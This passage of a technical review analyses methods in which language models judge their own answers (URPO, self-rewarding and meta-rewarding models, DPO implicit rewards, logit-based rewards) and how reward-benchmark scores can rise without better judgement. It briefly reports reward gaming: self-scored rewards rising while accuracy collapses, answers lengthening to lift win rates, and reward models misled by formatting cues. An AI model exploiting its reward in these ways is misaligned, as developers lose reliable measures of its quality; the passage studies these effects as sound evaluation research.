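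Training the judge explicitly helped far more. Wu and Raghunathan gave one copy of the judge the reference solution, which makes errors easier to locate, and trained another copy to give the same feedback without seeing it. With the original Qwen3-8B answering, success on one set of hard problems reached 27.4% by the end of the loop with this judge, compared with 20.6% with an untrained one. Rewarding the judge only for correct verdicts helped marginally. A judge in this loop has to locate the error as well as detect that there is one, and rewards based on final answers do not train it to locate errors.

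### How URPO combines answering and judging

URPO, the method that replaces a separate reward model with the policy's own evaluations, mixes three kinds of data in one training run. All three use GRPO:

- **Reasoning problems:** about 105,000 maths problems and 14,000 coding problems, whose answers a program checks.
- **Preference data:** questions with two or more answers in a known order of quality, from five public datasets. The model writes a score for each answer and earns reward for putting them in the right order.
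- **Open-ended instructions:** 180,000 prompts with no answer to check against. The model writes eight answers, receives all eight back in a single prompt, and scores them. Those scores become the rewards for the answers.

The first 100 steps leave out the open-ended instructions, so that the model has practised judging before its scores count for anything.

The reward for ranking is Kendall's tau, a standard measure of agreement between two orderings. For N answers with model scores s and reference grades g (higher is better), it is

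τ = 2 / (N(N − 1)) × Σ sign[(s_i − s_j)(g_i − g_j)]

where the sum runs over all pairs of answers. Each pair in the right order counts +1, each pair in the wrong order −1, and a tie 0. The fraction in front averages over the pairs.

Suppose the correct order of three answers is A, B, C. Four sampled judgements might earn these rewards:

| Scores for A, B, C | A and B | A and C | B and C | Reward |
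|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9, 6, 3 | +1 | +1 | +1 | 1 |
| 8, 6, 6 | +1 | +1 | 0 | 0.67 |
| 8, 5, 6 | +1 | +1 | −1 | 0.33 |
| 2, 5, 7 | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |

The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.76, so the GRPO advantages are +0.99, +0.55, +0.11 and −1.65. The third judgement gets one pair wrong but still becomes slightly more likely, because its reward is above the group's average.

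This reward depends only on the order of the scores, so 9.1, 9.0 and 8.9 would get the same reward as 9, 6 and 3. But when the model scores its own open-ended answers, the gaps between scores also matter. Scores of 9, 8, 8 and 1 strongly discourage the last answer and barely distinguish the others, while 9, 6, 4 and 1 spread the encouragement more evenly. URPO therefore trains the order of the scores but also relies on their spacing, for which it has no reference.

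Self-scoring also carries the risk that the reward keeps rising while accuracy collapses. This eventually happened in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), which likewise rewards a model with its own evaluations.

### Is the better evaluator a byproduct?

Lu and colleagues compare URPO's RewardBench score of 85.15 with a dedicated judge's 83.55. Half of URPO's training data consisted of judging exercises, so its judging ability is at most partly a byproduct of learning to answer. Lu and colleagues also trained the 7-billion-parameter base model on other mixes, which help separate the effects of the different kinds of training data. The last column gives AlpacaEval scores, the share of everyday requests on which a GPT-4-class model picks the trained model's answer over a reference answer.

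| Training data | Chat | Hard chat | Safety | Reasoning | RewardBench average | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 65.6 | 46.6 | 65.8 | 50.8 | 57.22 | 41.61 |
| Reasoning and instructions | 76.4 | 48.9 | 61.4 | 62.9 | 62.39 | Not reported |
| Preferences only (the dedicated judge) | 96.7 | 63.8 | 86.9 | 86.8 | 83.55 | Not reported |
| Preferences and instructions | 93.2 | 71.7 | 88.7 | 85.3 | 84.70 | 43.11 |
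| Preferences and reasoning | 94.7 | 73.7 | 87.4 | 84.9 | 85.15 | 31.43 |
| All three in equal parts | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported | 44.84 |

Preference data alone raised the average by 26.3 points, nearly the full rise of 27.9. Without it, the model gained 5.2 points, stayed at chance on hard chat and got worse on safety. Lu and colleagues conclude that human preference data appears essential for a base model to judge itself reliably.

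Even the 5.2 points come only partly from learning to answer. In that run the model also scored its own open-ended answers, and it started as a base model, with little training in following instructions. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, Alibaba's ordinary chat version of the same model, scores 78.50. Much of the gap between 57 and 78 probably comes from learning to follow the instructions in a judging prompt.

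The section scores do not support Lu and colleagues' claim that the last 1.6 points, from 83.55 to 85.15, come from reasoning skills that carry over to judging. The model that also trained on reasoning problems scored about two points lower on reasoning than the dedicated judge and ten points higher on hard chat. Its whole lead comes from hard chat. Replacing the reasoning problems with open-ended instructions gave nearly the same average and a slightly higher reasoning score. Some variety in the training data seems to help, but there is no sign that practice in maths helps the model judge reasoning in particular. The preference data may also overlap with the benchmark, which adds to the uncertainty.

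The best judge and the best policy are also different models. The model that scored 85.15 was trained without open-ended instructions, and its AlpacaEval score of 31.43 is ten points below the untrained base model's. Lu and colleagues' policy result of 44.84 comes from a model trained on an equal mix of all three kinds of data, and they give no RewardBench score for it. This second model's judgements served as rewards, so the accuracy of the judge behind the policy result is unknown.

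### What URPO's policy gain isolates

With the dedicated judge supplying rewards for open-ended answers, ordinary GRPO reached 42.24 on AlpacaEval and an average of 32.66 on maths tests. URPO reached 44.84 and 35.66. It also led on AlpacaEval from three other starting points, by 3.0, 2.5 and 5.3 points, so that lead is unlikely to be noise. Its lead in maths was much less consistent, at 0.2, −0.2 and 1.0 points.

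These comparisons show that the whole URPO procedure beats the pipeline Lu and colleagues built as a baseline. They do not show that the policy's own judgements make better rewards, because several things changed together:

- URPO's policy trained on preference data, while the baseline policy trained only on reasoning problems and instructions.
- URPO's judge changed during training, while the baseline's judge stayed fixed.
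- URPO's judge had practised reasoning, while the dedicated judge had seen only preference data.
- URPO began with 100 steps without open-ended instructions.

The first difference could matter a great deal, because Chen and colleagues found that judging practice improves answers by itself. The URPO results hint at the same effect. The model trained on preferences and reasoning never scored its own open-ended answers, yet it averaged 35.03 in maths, 2.4 points above the baseline. Most of URPO's three-point lead in maths therefore does not require self-scoring. However, this evidence is weak because that model also spent more of its training on maths.

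Two further runs would settle much of this. One would train the policy on all three kinds of data but take the rewards for open-ended answers from the dedicated judge, which would show whether self-scoring helps at all. The other would score the policy with a copy of itself frozen after the first 100 steps, which would show whether it matters that the judge keeps improving.

### Self-rewarding models in 2024

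In *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) popularized the idea that a model's judging improves along with its answers. They used Llama 2 70B, an open model from Meta that is larger than most in this field. The model wrote four answers to each prompt and scored them out of 5. The researchers then paired the highest- and lowest-scoring answers for Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which trains a model on preferred and rejected answers without a separate reward model. The improved model repeated the process.

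Yuan and colleagues measured how often the model ordered two answers the way people had:

| Stage | Agreement with human rankings |
|---|---|
| After training on example answers | 65.1% |
| After adding 1,630 judging examples | 78.7% |
| After one round of self-rewarding | 80.4% |
| After two rounds | 81.7% |

The explicit judging examples account for 13.6 of the 16.6 points. The two rounds of self-rewarding, which trained the model only to answer, added 3.0. Yuan and colleagues suggest that a model that follows instructions better also follows judging instructions better. That is plausible, but three points is not much more than chance variation on a test of only about 190 prompts, or roughly 500 pairs of answers.

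They also found that the wording of the judging prompt mattered more than any of the training. With a different five-point scale, the model at the first stage agreed with people on 26.6% of pairs instead of 65.1%. A figure that far below 50% probably reflects many tied scores. If someone used that prompt before training and the better one afterwards, they would measure a gain of 38 points even if training had not changed the model's judging at all.

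*Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024) argues that self-rewarding trains a model's answers but neglects its judging. Its method has the model judge the same answer several times, compare its own judgements, and train on the ones it prefers. The experiments used Llama-3-8B-Instruct and compared the method with the original self-rewarding method.

On 170 pairs of answers chosen with GPT-4's help, the untrained model agreed with GPT-4 56.0% of the time. Over four rounds, the self-rewarding baseline agreed 56.5%, 52.7%, 55.7% and 53.0% of the time, and the new method 56.5%, 55.1%, 58.6% and 57.4%. With so few pairs, the standard error is almost four points, so neither method produced a measurably better judge on this test.

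Both methods did better when each model was tested on its own pairs, made by pairing its best and worst answers from seven. By the last round they agreed with GPT-4 about equally often, at 64.4% and 64.5%. But the models were tested on different pairs, and the test is easier for a judge that picks answers with a clearer difference in quality.

The new method also made the judge give higher scores. After one round of training, the model preferred the judgement with the higher score 98% of the time, up from 63%, and over two rounds its average score for an answer rose from 4.1 to more than 4.7 out of 5. The paper acknowledges that the judge improved little on answers from other sources, and that its closer agreement with human rankings did not last. Yet the policy's length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval rose from 22.9% to 39.4%, so a policy can evidently improve a great deal even when its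 judge hardly does.

Later tests with smaller models were less favourable. Zhou, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Consistency of the Internal Reward Models Improves Self-Rewarding Language Models*, applied the original method to two versions of Mistral-7B, including 2,000 judging examples at the start. The resulting models judged about 50% and 60% of RewardBench pairs correctly, even with ties excluded.

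Zhou and colleagues also compared the model's written verdicts with preferences read from its probabilities, and the two disagreed on about half of all pairs. In each disagreement one of them is wrong, so their error rates add up to at least about 50%, and at least one of them has an error rate of about 25% or more.

The stronger version's unadjusted win rate on AlpacaEval rose from 16.1% to 28.4%, but its answers nearly doubled in length. Its length-adjusted win rate peaked at 26.7% after the first round and fell to 24.0% by the third. *Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards* (2024) also found a drop in the third round when training pairs were chosen using a model's own written verdicts.

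A later paper, *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025), had a more encouraging result. It trained models on a small set of judging examples and then on maths, with rewards for individual steps. The models remained good at judging steps without further judging examples, and their judging improved along with their maths. *Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026) also defends self-rewarding mathematically, but it defines the reward as the probability the model gives to an answer, so its guarantees do not extend to written verdicts.

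### How much of a gain comes from learning to answer

Most of a model's improvement as a judge comes from practice in judging. In the URPO experiments, training without preference data produced about a fifth of the total gain on RewardBench. In Yuan and colleagues' experiments, training on answers produced a similar share of the gain in agreement with people. Both shares probably overestimate how much learning to answer improves judging, because the first includes the effects of self-scoring and better instruction following, and the second comes from a model already trained on 1,630 judging examples.

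Chen's 7-billion-parameter model is the main exception, gaining 4.4 points from answering practice alone. Together with the step-judging result, this suggests that if a judge already understands the task, learning to answer may improve it by adding knowledge of the subject. But answering practice didn't help the 3-billion-parameter model or SPARK's text model, though both could judge close to or better than chance on their tests.

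Even the exception is hard to interpret, because Chen's models may have already practiced judging. They were chat versions, which had been through Alibaba's general post-training before the experiment began. If that training included examples of grading or comparing answers, then "answering only" describes just the last stage of their training. A cleaner test would start from a base model, teach it to follow instructions with data that contains no judging, and measure its judging before and after RLVR, counting unreadable verdicts separately. None of these studies included that test.

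## Do evaluators read from a policy's probabilities or value estimates generalise?

A written verdict can be unreadable, tied, or sensitive to the wording of the judging prompt, so a gain in benchmark score may reflect only better formatting. Researchers can avoid most of these problems by ranking answers with numbers the model already computes. Every language model assigns a probability to any given answer, and PPO training also produces a value function that forecasts reward.

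### How preference training defines a reward

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, derived DPO, the training method behind self-rewarding models, from ordinary reinforcement learning with a reward model, in four steps:

1. Start with the usual goal. The policy π should earn a high reward r(x, y) for its answer y to prompt x, but stay close to a fixed reference policy π_ref, normally the model as it was before this training. The coefficient β sets the cost of moving away: maximise E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref).
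2. Solve for the best policy. It multiplies each answer's reference probability by a factor that grows with the reward: π(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x). Dividing by Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1.
3. Rearrange the formula to give the reward: r(x, y) = β log[π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)] + β log Z(x).
4. Put this reward into the Bradley–Terry model, which needs only the gap between two scores. The term β log Z(x) depends only on the prompt, so it is the same for both answers and cancels.

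The resulting training loss contains only the probabilities of the policy and the reference. Minimising it makes preferred answers more likely relative to rejected ones, although the probabilities of both can fall. The loss is also the standard one for fitting a reward model, with β log(π/π_ref) as the score. The trained policy can therefore also score answers, and researchers call this score its implicit reward.

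Suppose the prompt asks for the capital of Australia. The reference model answers "Canberra" with probability 0.10 and "Sydney" with probability 0.60. After preference training, the probabilities are 0.20 and 0.40. With β = 1, the implicit reward is log(0.20/0.10) = 0.69 for "Canberra" and log(0.40/0.60) = −0.41 for "Sydney". The gap of 1.10 corresponds to a 75% chance that "Canberra" is the better answer. The implicit reward depends on how training changed each probability, so the judge correctly prefers "Canberra" even though the policy still answers "Sydney" twice as often.

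In theory, the implicit reward is as good as an explicit reward model, which computes its score with an added output layer. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) proves that if a policy is the exact optimum for some explicit reward, its implicit reward equals that reward up to the prompt-only term. But real training uses a limited number of pairs, and two evaluators that rank those pairs the same way can rank other answers differently. Rafailov and colleagues left open how well DPO policies generalise to unfamiliar data.

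### Accuracy on unfamiliar data

Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024), in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, trained DPO policies and explicit reward models on the same preference data, starting from the same three chat models with 2 or 7 billion parameters. They trained each policy and reward model on one of three datasets. UltraFeedback contains GPT-4's preferences, while Chatbot Arena and HH-RLHF contain human preferences. They then tested the policies' implicit rewards and the explicit reward models on new pairs from the training dataset and on pairs from five other datasets.

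On new pairs from the training dataset, the implicit rewards got 76.7% right and the explicit ones 76.6%, averaged over the nine combinations of model and dataset. On the other datasets, the averages fell to 63.5% and 66.3%, and the explicit rewards were more accurate in all nine combinations. Lin and colleagues report that, over all their tests with unfamiliar data, the implicit rewards were 3 points less accurate than the explicit ones on average and 7 points less at worst.

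That disadvantage is consistent but small. Both kinds of judge lost 10 to 13 points when the dataset changed, several times the difference between them.

Lin and colleagues also varied prompts and answers separately. In one test, judges trained on summaries of Reddit posts judged summaries of news articles. In another, the prompts came from the same source as in training, but a newer model, LLaMA3-8B, wrote the answers. The implicit reward did worse in both. The second test is closer to reinforcement learning, where the policy keeps producing new kinds of answers to familiar prompts.

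They then used each judge to train a policy, starting from a 2-billion-parameter DPO policy with a length-adjusted win rate of 10.1% against GPT-4 on AlpacaEval. The policy wrote eight answers to each prompt, the judge picked the best and worst, and the policy was trained on that pair with DPO. After two rounds, the win rate was 13.9% with the explicit judge and 11.1% with the implicit one. The implicit judge was 3 or 4 points less accurate and produced about a quarter of the improvement.

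Lower accuracy may be only part of the explanation. The policy was already close to the optimum for its own implicit reward, so that reward provided little new information, whereas the explicit model was a separate source. An implicit reward from a different DPO policy would have been a useful control.

### Why rewording an answer changes its score

Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) show in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* that a DPO policy's implicit reward can recognise good answers even if the policy hasn't learned to write them. This refutes one proposed explanation for the weaker generalisation, that the policy has to learn to write good answers, which is often harder than recognising them. The implicit reward depends on changes in probability, and a tiny probability can double and still be tiny. They prove that an implicit reward can score every right answer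 above every wrong one by a margin δ even if the policy's chance of answering correctly grows by no more than a factor of exp(δ/β).

They confirmed this with a puzzle in which the model must find a route that visits every point of a network once and returns to the start. Such routes are easy to check but hard to find. A 1-billion-parameter implicit reward model distinguished valid routes from invalid ones 99.3% of the time, slightly better than the explicit model's 98.0%. Yet the implicit reward model failed to produce a single valid route. This is an extreme case of the separation between answering and judging that Chen and colleagues found.

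Razin and colleagues instead attribute the problem to reliance on particular words. An explicit reward model scores the network's internal representation of the whole answer. Answers with similar meanings tend to have similar representations, so training that raises one answer's score usually raises the scores of its paraphrases. The implicit reward is a sum over the answer's tokens (word-pieces), and making one token more likely takes probability away from the alternatives, including tokens with the same meaning.

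Suppose, for example, that a model can give one of four one-word replies, "Yes", "No", "Sure" or "Nope", with reference probabilities of 0.4, 0.4, 0.1 and 0.1, and trains on pairs in which "Yes" is preferred to "No". If the internal representations stay fixed, training changes the raw scores of only "Yes" and "No". The new probabilities might be 0.78, 0.09, 0.065 and 0.065. "Sure" and "Nope" have fallen by the same factor, so their implicit rewards are equal and cannot be used to rank them. Razin and colleagues prove that under these conditions the implicit reward always has 50% accuracy on unseen words, while an explicit reward model can generalise if its representations capture the words' meaning.

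With longer answers, implicit rewards can do worse than chance. Researchers trained small models to prefer four sentences expressing agreement with a statement over four expressing disagreement. Explicit reward models and implicit rewards both ranked every pair correctly, even with new statements. When the researchers paraphrased the sentences, the explicit models still ranked every pair correctly, but the implicit rewards got only about 2% right. Training had lowered the implicit scores of paraphrased agreement and raised those of paraphrased disagreement, which a test set that reused the original sentences would not have detected.

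They ran a more realistic test on six models with 1 to 8 billion parameters:

| Training data | Test data | Explicit reward | Implicit reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback (chat) | New pairs from the same dataset | 75.2 | 64.6 |
| UltraFeedback (chat) | The same test, paraphrased or translated | 66.5 | 60.2 |
| UltraFeedback (chat) | Maths and code | 62.1 | 72.0 |
| RewardMATH (maths) | New pairs from the same dataset | 97.1 | 97.2 |
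| RewardMATH (maths) | Maths pairs from RewardBench | 98.8 | 51.5 |
| RewardMATH (maths) | Chat and code | 50.5 | 51.7 |

The two maths-trained judges give the clearest reason to doubt that accuracy on one dataset will generalise. They performed about equally well on new pairs from their own dataset, but on maths pairs from another source, one was almost perfect and the other did no better than chance. Training on maths didn't help either judge with chat and code.

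Among the chat-trained judges, however, the implicit reward was ten points better than the explicit one on maths and code. Lin and colleagues found the opposite with their smallest model after training it on UltraFeedback. On RewardBench's reasoning pairs, which are also maths and code, its implicit reward scored 71.7% and the explicit version scored 83.0%. The studies used different models and training settings, and neither explains the result. The sensitivity to wording is well established, but it is unclear which kind of judge generalises better to a new subject.

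Razin and colleagues also trained a model to output "Yes" if an answer was good, and used the probability of "Yes" as the score. Like the explicit reward models, this judge was less sensitive to wording than the implicit reward. So how researchers read a score from a model can matter as much as the model's training data.

Results from 2026 mostly agree. On *RMGAP* (2026), a benchmark of how well reward models handle diverse preferences, the implicit reward of an 8-billion-parameter DPO policy scores 55.4 in one set of results and 31.1 in the other. Four explicit reward models of similar size score between 62 and 70 in the first set and between 38 and 49 in the second. This comparison is less controlled because the models were trained on different data.

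*Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* (2026) compared several versions of DPO on UltraFeedback and two unfamiliar datasets. Two versions, both meant to stop training from making good answers less likely, lost more accuracy as judges than the others. Developers who adjust training to improve the policy can therefore weaken the judge without noticing.

### A reward inside every language model

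Li, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Generalist Reward Models*, make a bolder claim. They argue that any model trained to predict text already contains a reward model, which needs no preference data. The derivation goes as follows:

1. Treat writing as a series of decisions. The state s is the text so far, and the action a is the next token.
2. Assume that the people who wrote the training text were maximising some unknown reward while keeping their choices varied. The probability of each token is then proportional to exp(Q(s, a)/α), where Q is the reward for that token plus the value of what can follow it, and α controls the variety.
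3. Look for the Q that makes the training text most likely. Next-token prediction solves the same problem, with the model's logits (its raw scores for each token) in place of Q. The logits are therefore a valid solution for Q.
4. Subtract the value of the next state, V(s′), to get the reward for a single token: r(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s′).
5. Add up the rewards over the whole answer. The intermediate values cancel and leave r(answer) = α log π(answer | prompt) + V(prompt).

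V(prompt) is the same for two answers to the same prompt, so this judge gives the higher score to the answer the model is more likely to write. In the earlier example, it would choose "Sydney" both before and after preference training. DPO's implicit reward avoids that mistake because it compares each answer's probability with its probability under the reference model.

The conclusion depends on an assumption about the training text. Pan and colleagues point out that the proof treats this text as the work of near-optimal experts, which is a poor description of the web. Li and colleagues acknowledge that answers common in the training data get higher rewards, and that training on this reward could amplify a model's biases.

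Their accuracy guarantee is also very weak for answers of ordinary length. It limits the error in a predicted preference to αHε/2, where H is the number of tokens and ε is the model's largest error in any token's log probability. Because an error in a probability cannot exceed 1, the guarantee is informative only when this limit is below 1. For a 500-token answer with α = 1, that requires ε below 0.004, so the model would have to match the ideal writer's probability for every token in every context to within about 0.4%.

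Total probability also tends to favour short answers, since each extra token lowers it. In practice, the researchers gave later tokens less weight. On RM-Bench, a reward benchmark with subtle errors and deliberate differences in style, each token counted 7% less than the one before, down to a minimum of 3% of the first token's weight, so the judge relied mainly on the opening of each answer. With unequal weights, the intermediate values no longer cancel, so the score differs from the one in the derivation. The researchers used different weights on another benchmark and gave no reason for the choice.

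| Judge | RM-Bench average | Chat | Maths | Code | Safety | Hard pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward from logits (Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct) | 70.2 | 84.7 | 56.7 | 53.2 | 91.2 | 49.4 |
| Same model, probability of "Yes" | 64.6 | 60.1 | 58.5 | 36.8 | 86.4 | 57.8 |
| Best trained reward model in the comparison | 70.1 | 69.5 | 60.6 | 54.5 | 95.7 | 46.6 |

Li and colleagues conclude that the reward from logits can outperform trained reward models, but the lead is 0.1 points. It comes entirely from chat, and the trained model is ahead in the other three subjects. In the hard pairs, where the worse answer has the more attractive style, the reward from logits was no better than guessing. The same model did eight points better when the researchers asked it whether the answer was good.

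Instructions can also change this judge's preferences. It chose the academic-style answer 77% of the time when told to act as an academic, but only 30% of the time when told to act as an entertainment specialist. This is useful for personalisation, but the instruction may only make text in a certain style more likely, which would not require any judgement of quality.

Finally, they used the reward to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B on maths problems, with a frozen copy of the model supplying the scores. Its average on five maths tests rose from 33.0 to 38.8. This is a real gain, but they compared the trained model only with the untrained one. Reinforcement learning on this reward makes a policy's likely answers even more likely. This can raise accuracy, much as a majority vote does, provided the model's most likely answer is usually right. It can also stop rambling like that in the paper's example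 of an answer from before training. Runs with a random reward, or one that only checked formatting, would show how much the judge contributed.

Li and colleagues also prove that once the policy is optimal for this reward, extracting a new reward from it and training again changes nothing. Later work has still built on the idea. *LC-ERD* (2026) uses the same derivation to reward reasoning, and *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) uses token probabilities to train judges of individual reasoning steps without human labels.

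### Keeping the value function

PPO's value function predicts the reward from each point in an answer. If the reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, it estimates the policy's chance of finishing correctly. The value function learns this from the policy's own rollouts, which are the same kind of answer it will later rank.

In *Putting the Value Back in RL*, Sareen, Moss and colleagues (2025) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter maths model with PPO and used its value function to choose among the model's solutions to MATH-500 problems. Averaging the value function's forecasts over a whole solution worked better than using the last one. The value function was useful for judging solutions, but less so than their main method, and they did not test it outside the kind of maths it was trained on.

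The paper's main method trains the policy itself to answer "Yes" or "No" when asked whether a solution is correct, and uses the probability of "Yes" as the score. It trains on marked rollouts, as SPARK later did, and despite the paper's title it does not keep a value function. Because the model has practised judging, we can infer little from its gains about the effect of learning to answer problems.

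Sareen and colleagues mostly used these scores for weighted voting, which adds up the scores of all solutions that reach the same answer. If three solutions give 12 with scores of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.2, and two give 15 with scores of 0.9 and 0.8, then 15 wins by 1.7 to 0.7, although majority voting would choose 12. Weighted voting tolerates some scoring errors, because one badly overrated solution rarely decides the result.

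With 512 solutions per problem, the method was 4 points more accurate on MATH-500 than ordinary training with scores from the untrained judge. It also did better on harder maths problems, and by more than 10 points on graduate-level physics questions, although the model had practised judging only on maths. But the trained model had also become better at answering, so these gains do not measure its judging alone.

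A further test separates the two by having the trained judge score solutions written by the original model, which solves only 34.1% of the problems on a single attempt. Weighted voting with these scores was 5 points more accurate than a simple majority vote. Although the judge had learned from the trained policy's solutions, it could evidently also score a much weaker model's solutions usefully, at least within the same model family and subject.

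Practice at judging could also harm the policy. With GRPO, giving judging more weight raised judging accuracy from about 50%, which is chance, to about 80%, but answering accuracy fell from about 54% to 35%. Another algorithm, leave-one-out PPO, reached similar judging accuracy without this collapse. Sareen and colleagues did not use any of these judges to provide the reward in reinforcement learning.

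### What the benchmark scores would have predicted

Sareen and colleagues give no reward-benchmark scores, so their tests on physics and harder maths cannot show whether a benchmark would have predicted the results. The reward from logits has benchmark scores, but its training distribution is the undisclosed text behind a Qwen model, which makes it impossible to say which test pairs were unfamiliar. Lin and colleagues provide the most direct comparison, because they tested judges built on Gemma-2B both on RewardBench and on other preference datasets:

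| Training data | RewardBench, implicit | RewardBench, explicit | Other datasets, implicit | Other datasets, explicit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | 60.1 | 56.3 | 59.2 | 62.2 |
| HH-RLHF | 61.6 | 68.5 | 59.7 | 64.1 |
| UltraFeedback | 63.8 | 69.4 | 62.0 | 65.6 |

Of the two Arena-trained judges, the implicit one scored 3.8 points higher on RewardBench but 3 points lower elsewhere, so a developer who chose by RewardBench would have picked the wrong one. For the other two training sets, the judge that led on RewardBench also led elsewhere, but by a smaller margin.

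RewardBench did better at comparing judges of the same kind. It ranked both the three implicit rewards and the three explicit ones in the same order as the other datasets did. Three judges of each kind are too few to establish a rule, and the mix of other datasets varies slightly from row to row. Still, a side-effect evaluator is usually compared with a purpose-built reward model that computes its score differently, and RewardBench got that kind of comparison wrong here.

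## How can a benchmark score rise without better judgement?

RewardBench can rank two judges in the wrong order. It can also mislead when one model is tested before and after training, because the score depends not only on judgement but also on whether a program can read the verdicts, where the good answer appears in the prompt, how the wrong answers are formatted, and whether the model has practised on similar questions or prompts. Training can change how each of these affects the score.

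### Gains too small to explain

Some gains could be due to chance. If a judge gets a share p of n questions right, the standard error of its score is √(p(1 − p)/n). For a judge that scores 41% on the 183 maths questions of RewardBench 2, that is 3.6 points.

In Liu and colleagues' SPARK results, the 7-billion-parameter vision model gained 0.4 points on these questions and the text model gained 14.7. The vision model's gain amounts to less than one question and probably reflects partial credit for a tied rating, so it isn't evidence that the model judges better.

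The second gain amounts to 27 questions. Its standard error depends on how many verdicts changed, since both models answered the same questions. If training corrected 47 verdicts and made 20 correct ones wrong, the standard error of the gain is 4.3 points. If it corrected 32 and made 5 wrong, the standard error is 3.1 points. In both cases, the gain is more than three standard errors, so it is probably real, although a second training run might have produced a larger or smaller one.

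Reporting the better of two scores, as Malik and colleagues do for each generative judge, can also add a few points. If both prompting methods are equally good and their errors are independent, the better score on the maths questions will be about 2 points too high on average. This matters little when every model is treated the same way. But testing the original model with one prompt and the trained model with the better of two gives the trained model an advantage of up to 2 points.

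### Verdicts that a program can read

If the scoring program counts every unreadable verdict as wrong, then

score = share of usable verdicts × accuracy on usable verdicts

A judge that gives a usable verdict on 60% of pairs, and is right on 60% of those, scores 0.60 × 0.60 = 36%. If after training it always gives a usable verdict and is right 62% of the time, it scores 62%. Its score has risen by 26 points, though the accuracy of its usable verdicts has risen by only 2. These numbers are invented, but they are close to the rise from 35.5 to 62.1 that answering practice alone produced on the VL-RewardBench maths questions.

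The size of the gain also depends on the scoring rule. If the program gave half credit for an unreadable verdict, as if the judge had guessed, the same judge would have started at 56% and gained only 6 points.

Accuracy on readable verdicts can still mislead, because judges may ramble most on the hardest pairs. Suppose a judge gives no readable verdict on 40% of pairs, and would get only half of those right if it did. Training it to always answer would lower its accuracy on readable verdicts from 60% to 56%, even if none of its existing verdicts got worse. A fair comparison uses only the pairs on which the judge gave a readable verdict both before and after training.

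*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) measured this effect in purpose-built judges. The researchers trained Qwen3 models with up to 8 billion parameters to score answers from 0 to 9. The models first learned to imitate the reasoning and scores of a larger model, gpt-oss-120b, and then trained with GRPO. After the imitation stage, 5–10% of their outputs were malformed, for example because the judge repeated itself or never stopped. GRPO cut this to less than 1%, and the researchers found that the improvement from GRPO came mainly from better formatting.

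Their reward function helps to explain why. An invalid score earns −1, and a valid one earns 1 − (error)²/81. Suppose the right score is 6 and the judge produces four outputs:

| Judge's output | Reward | GRPO advantage | Advantage without the unreadable output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1.00 | +0.63 | +0.83 |
| 7 | 0.99 | +0.61 | +0.58 |
| 3 | 0.89 | +0.49 | −1.41 |
| Unreadable | −1.00 | −1.73 | – |

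When one output in a group is unreadable, training encourages a score that is three points off almost as much as the correct one. It discourages the inaccurate score only once every output is readable. A judge trained this way therefore tends to learn the format first.

Better formatting can explain only a modest gain if most verdicts were already usable. If the share of usable verdicts rises from 90% to 99% and accuracy on them stays at 70%, the benchmark score rises by 6.3 points. For formatting alone to add 26 points, the share of usable verdicts would have to start much lower.

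Verdicts can also be missing for reasons unrelated to the judge. Malik and colleagues note that commercial providers' safety filters may have blocked some requests in their safety domain.

### A preference for the first answer

Some judges favour an answer because of its position. Suppose a judge picks the first answer on 40% of pairs regardless of content, and gets 70% of the others right. With the order randomised, it scores 0.40 × 0.50 + 0.60 × 0.70 = 62%. If training removes the habit and the judge's accuracy when it considers content stays at 70%, the score rises by 8 points. On a benchmark with four candidates, where a blind choice is right only 25% of the time, the same change would raise the score by 18 points.

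*When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) recommends running every comparison twice, with the order swapped the second time, to separate such a gain from better judgement. If the preference flips, the researcher declares a tie or sends the pair to a person. The judge in the example would flip on 40% of pairs before training and on none afterwards, but its accuracy on consistent verdicts would stay at 70%.

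VL-RewardBench's majority vote over shuffled viewings doesn't provide this information.

### Surface cues in the answers

A judge can also score well by recognising what good answers look like in a particular test. In *reWordBench*, Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025) found such a cue in the maths pairs of the original RewardBench, where the good answer always has its result in a LaTeX box and the bad answer always has it under an "Answer" heading. When they swapped the formats without changing the mathematics, accuracy could fall from above 95% to 73%. Since 73% is well above chance, the judges weren't relying on the format alone.

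This cue matters for side-effect evaluators because RLVR often trains a policy to put its answers in a box, as SPARK does. The policy might then prefer boxed answers because they look like its own. In the URPO run without preference data, the score on RewardBench's reasoning section, which includes these maths pairs, rose by 12 points. Swapping the formats would show how much of that rise depends on the box.

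Wu and colleagues applied 28 kinds of rewriting to RewardBench and tested ten leading reward models, seven conventional and three generative. Some rewrites only added quotation marks, typos or paraphrases. Others were meant to mislead the models, such as adding the comment "bad" to every line of the correct program. Most changes affected both answers equally, so they should not have altered a good judge's ranking. Large and small models of both types lost accuracy, and some fell below chance. Among the conventional models, the one that scored highest on the original items lost first place under 18 of the 28 rewrites.

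They also trained a reward model to give an answer and its paraphrase similar scores, and compared it with an ordinary one:

| RewardBench section | Original items: ordinary model | Original items: paraphrase-trained | Rewritten items: ordinary model | Rewritten items: paraphrase-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 93.6 | 90.5 | 78.3 | 82.6 |
| Hard chat | 70.6 | 66.4 | 54.1 | 57.7 |
| Safety | 84.6 | 78.9 | 75.3 | 73.1 |
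| Reasoning | 86.6 | 84.9 | 65.9 | 69.1 |

The ordinary model leads in every section on the original items but in only one on the rewritten items. A developer who relied on RewardBench would therefore have chosen the judge that is more easily misled by wording.

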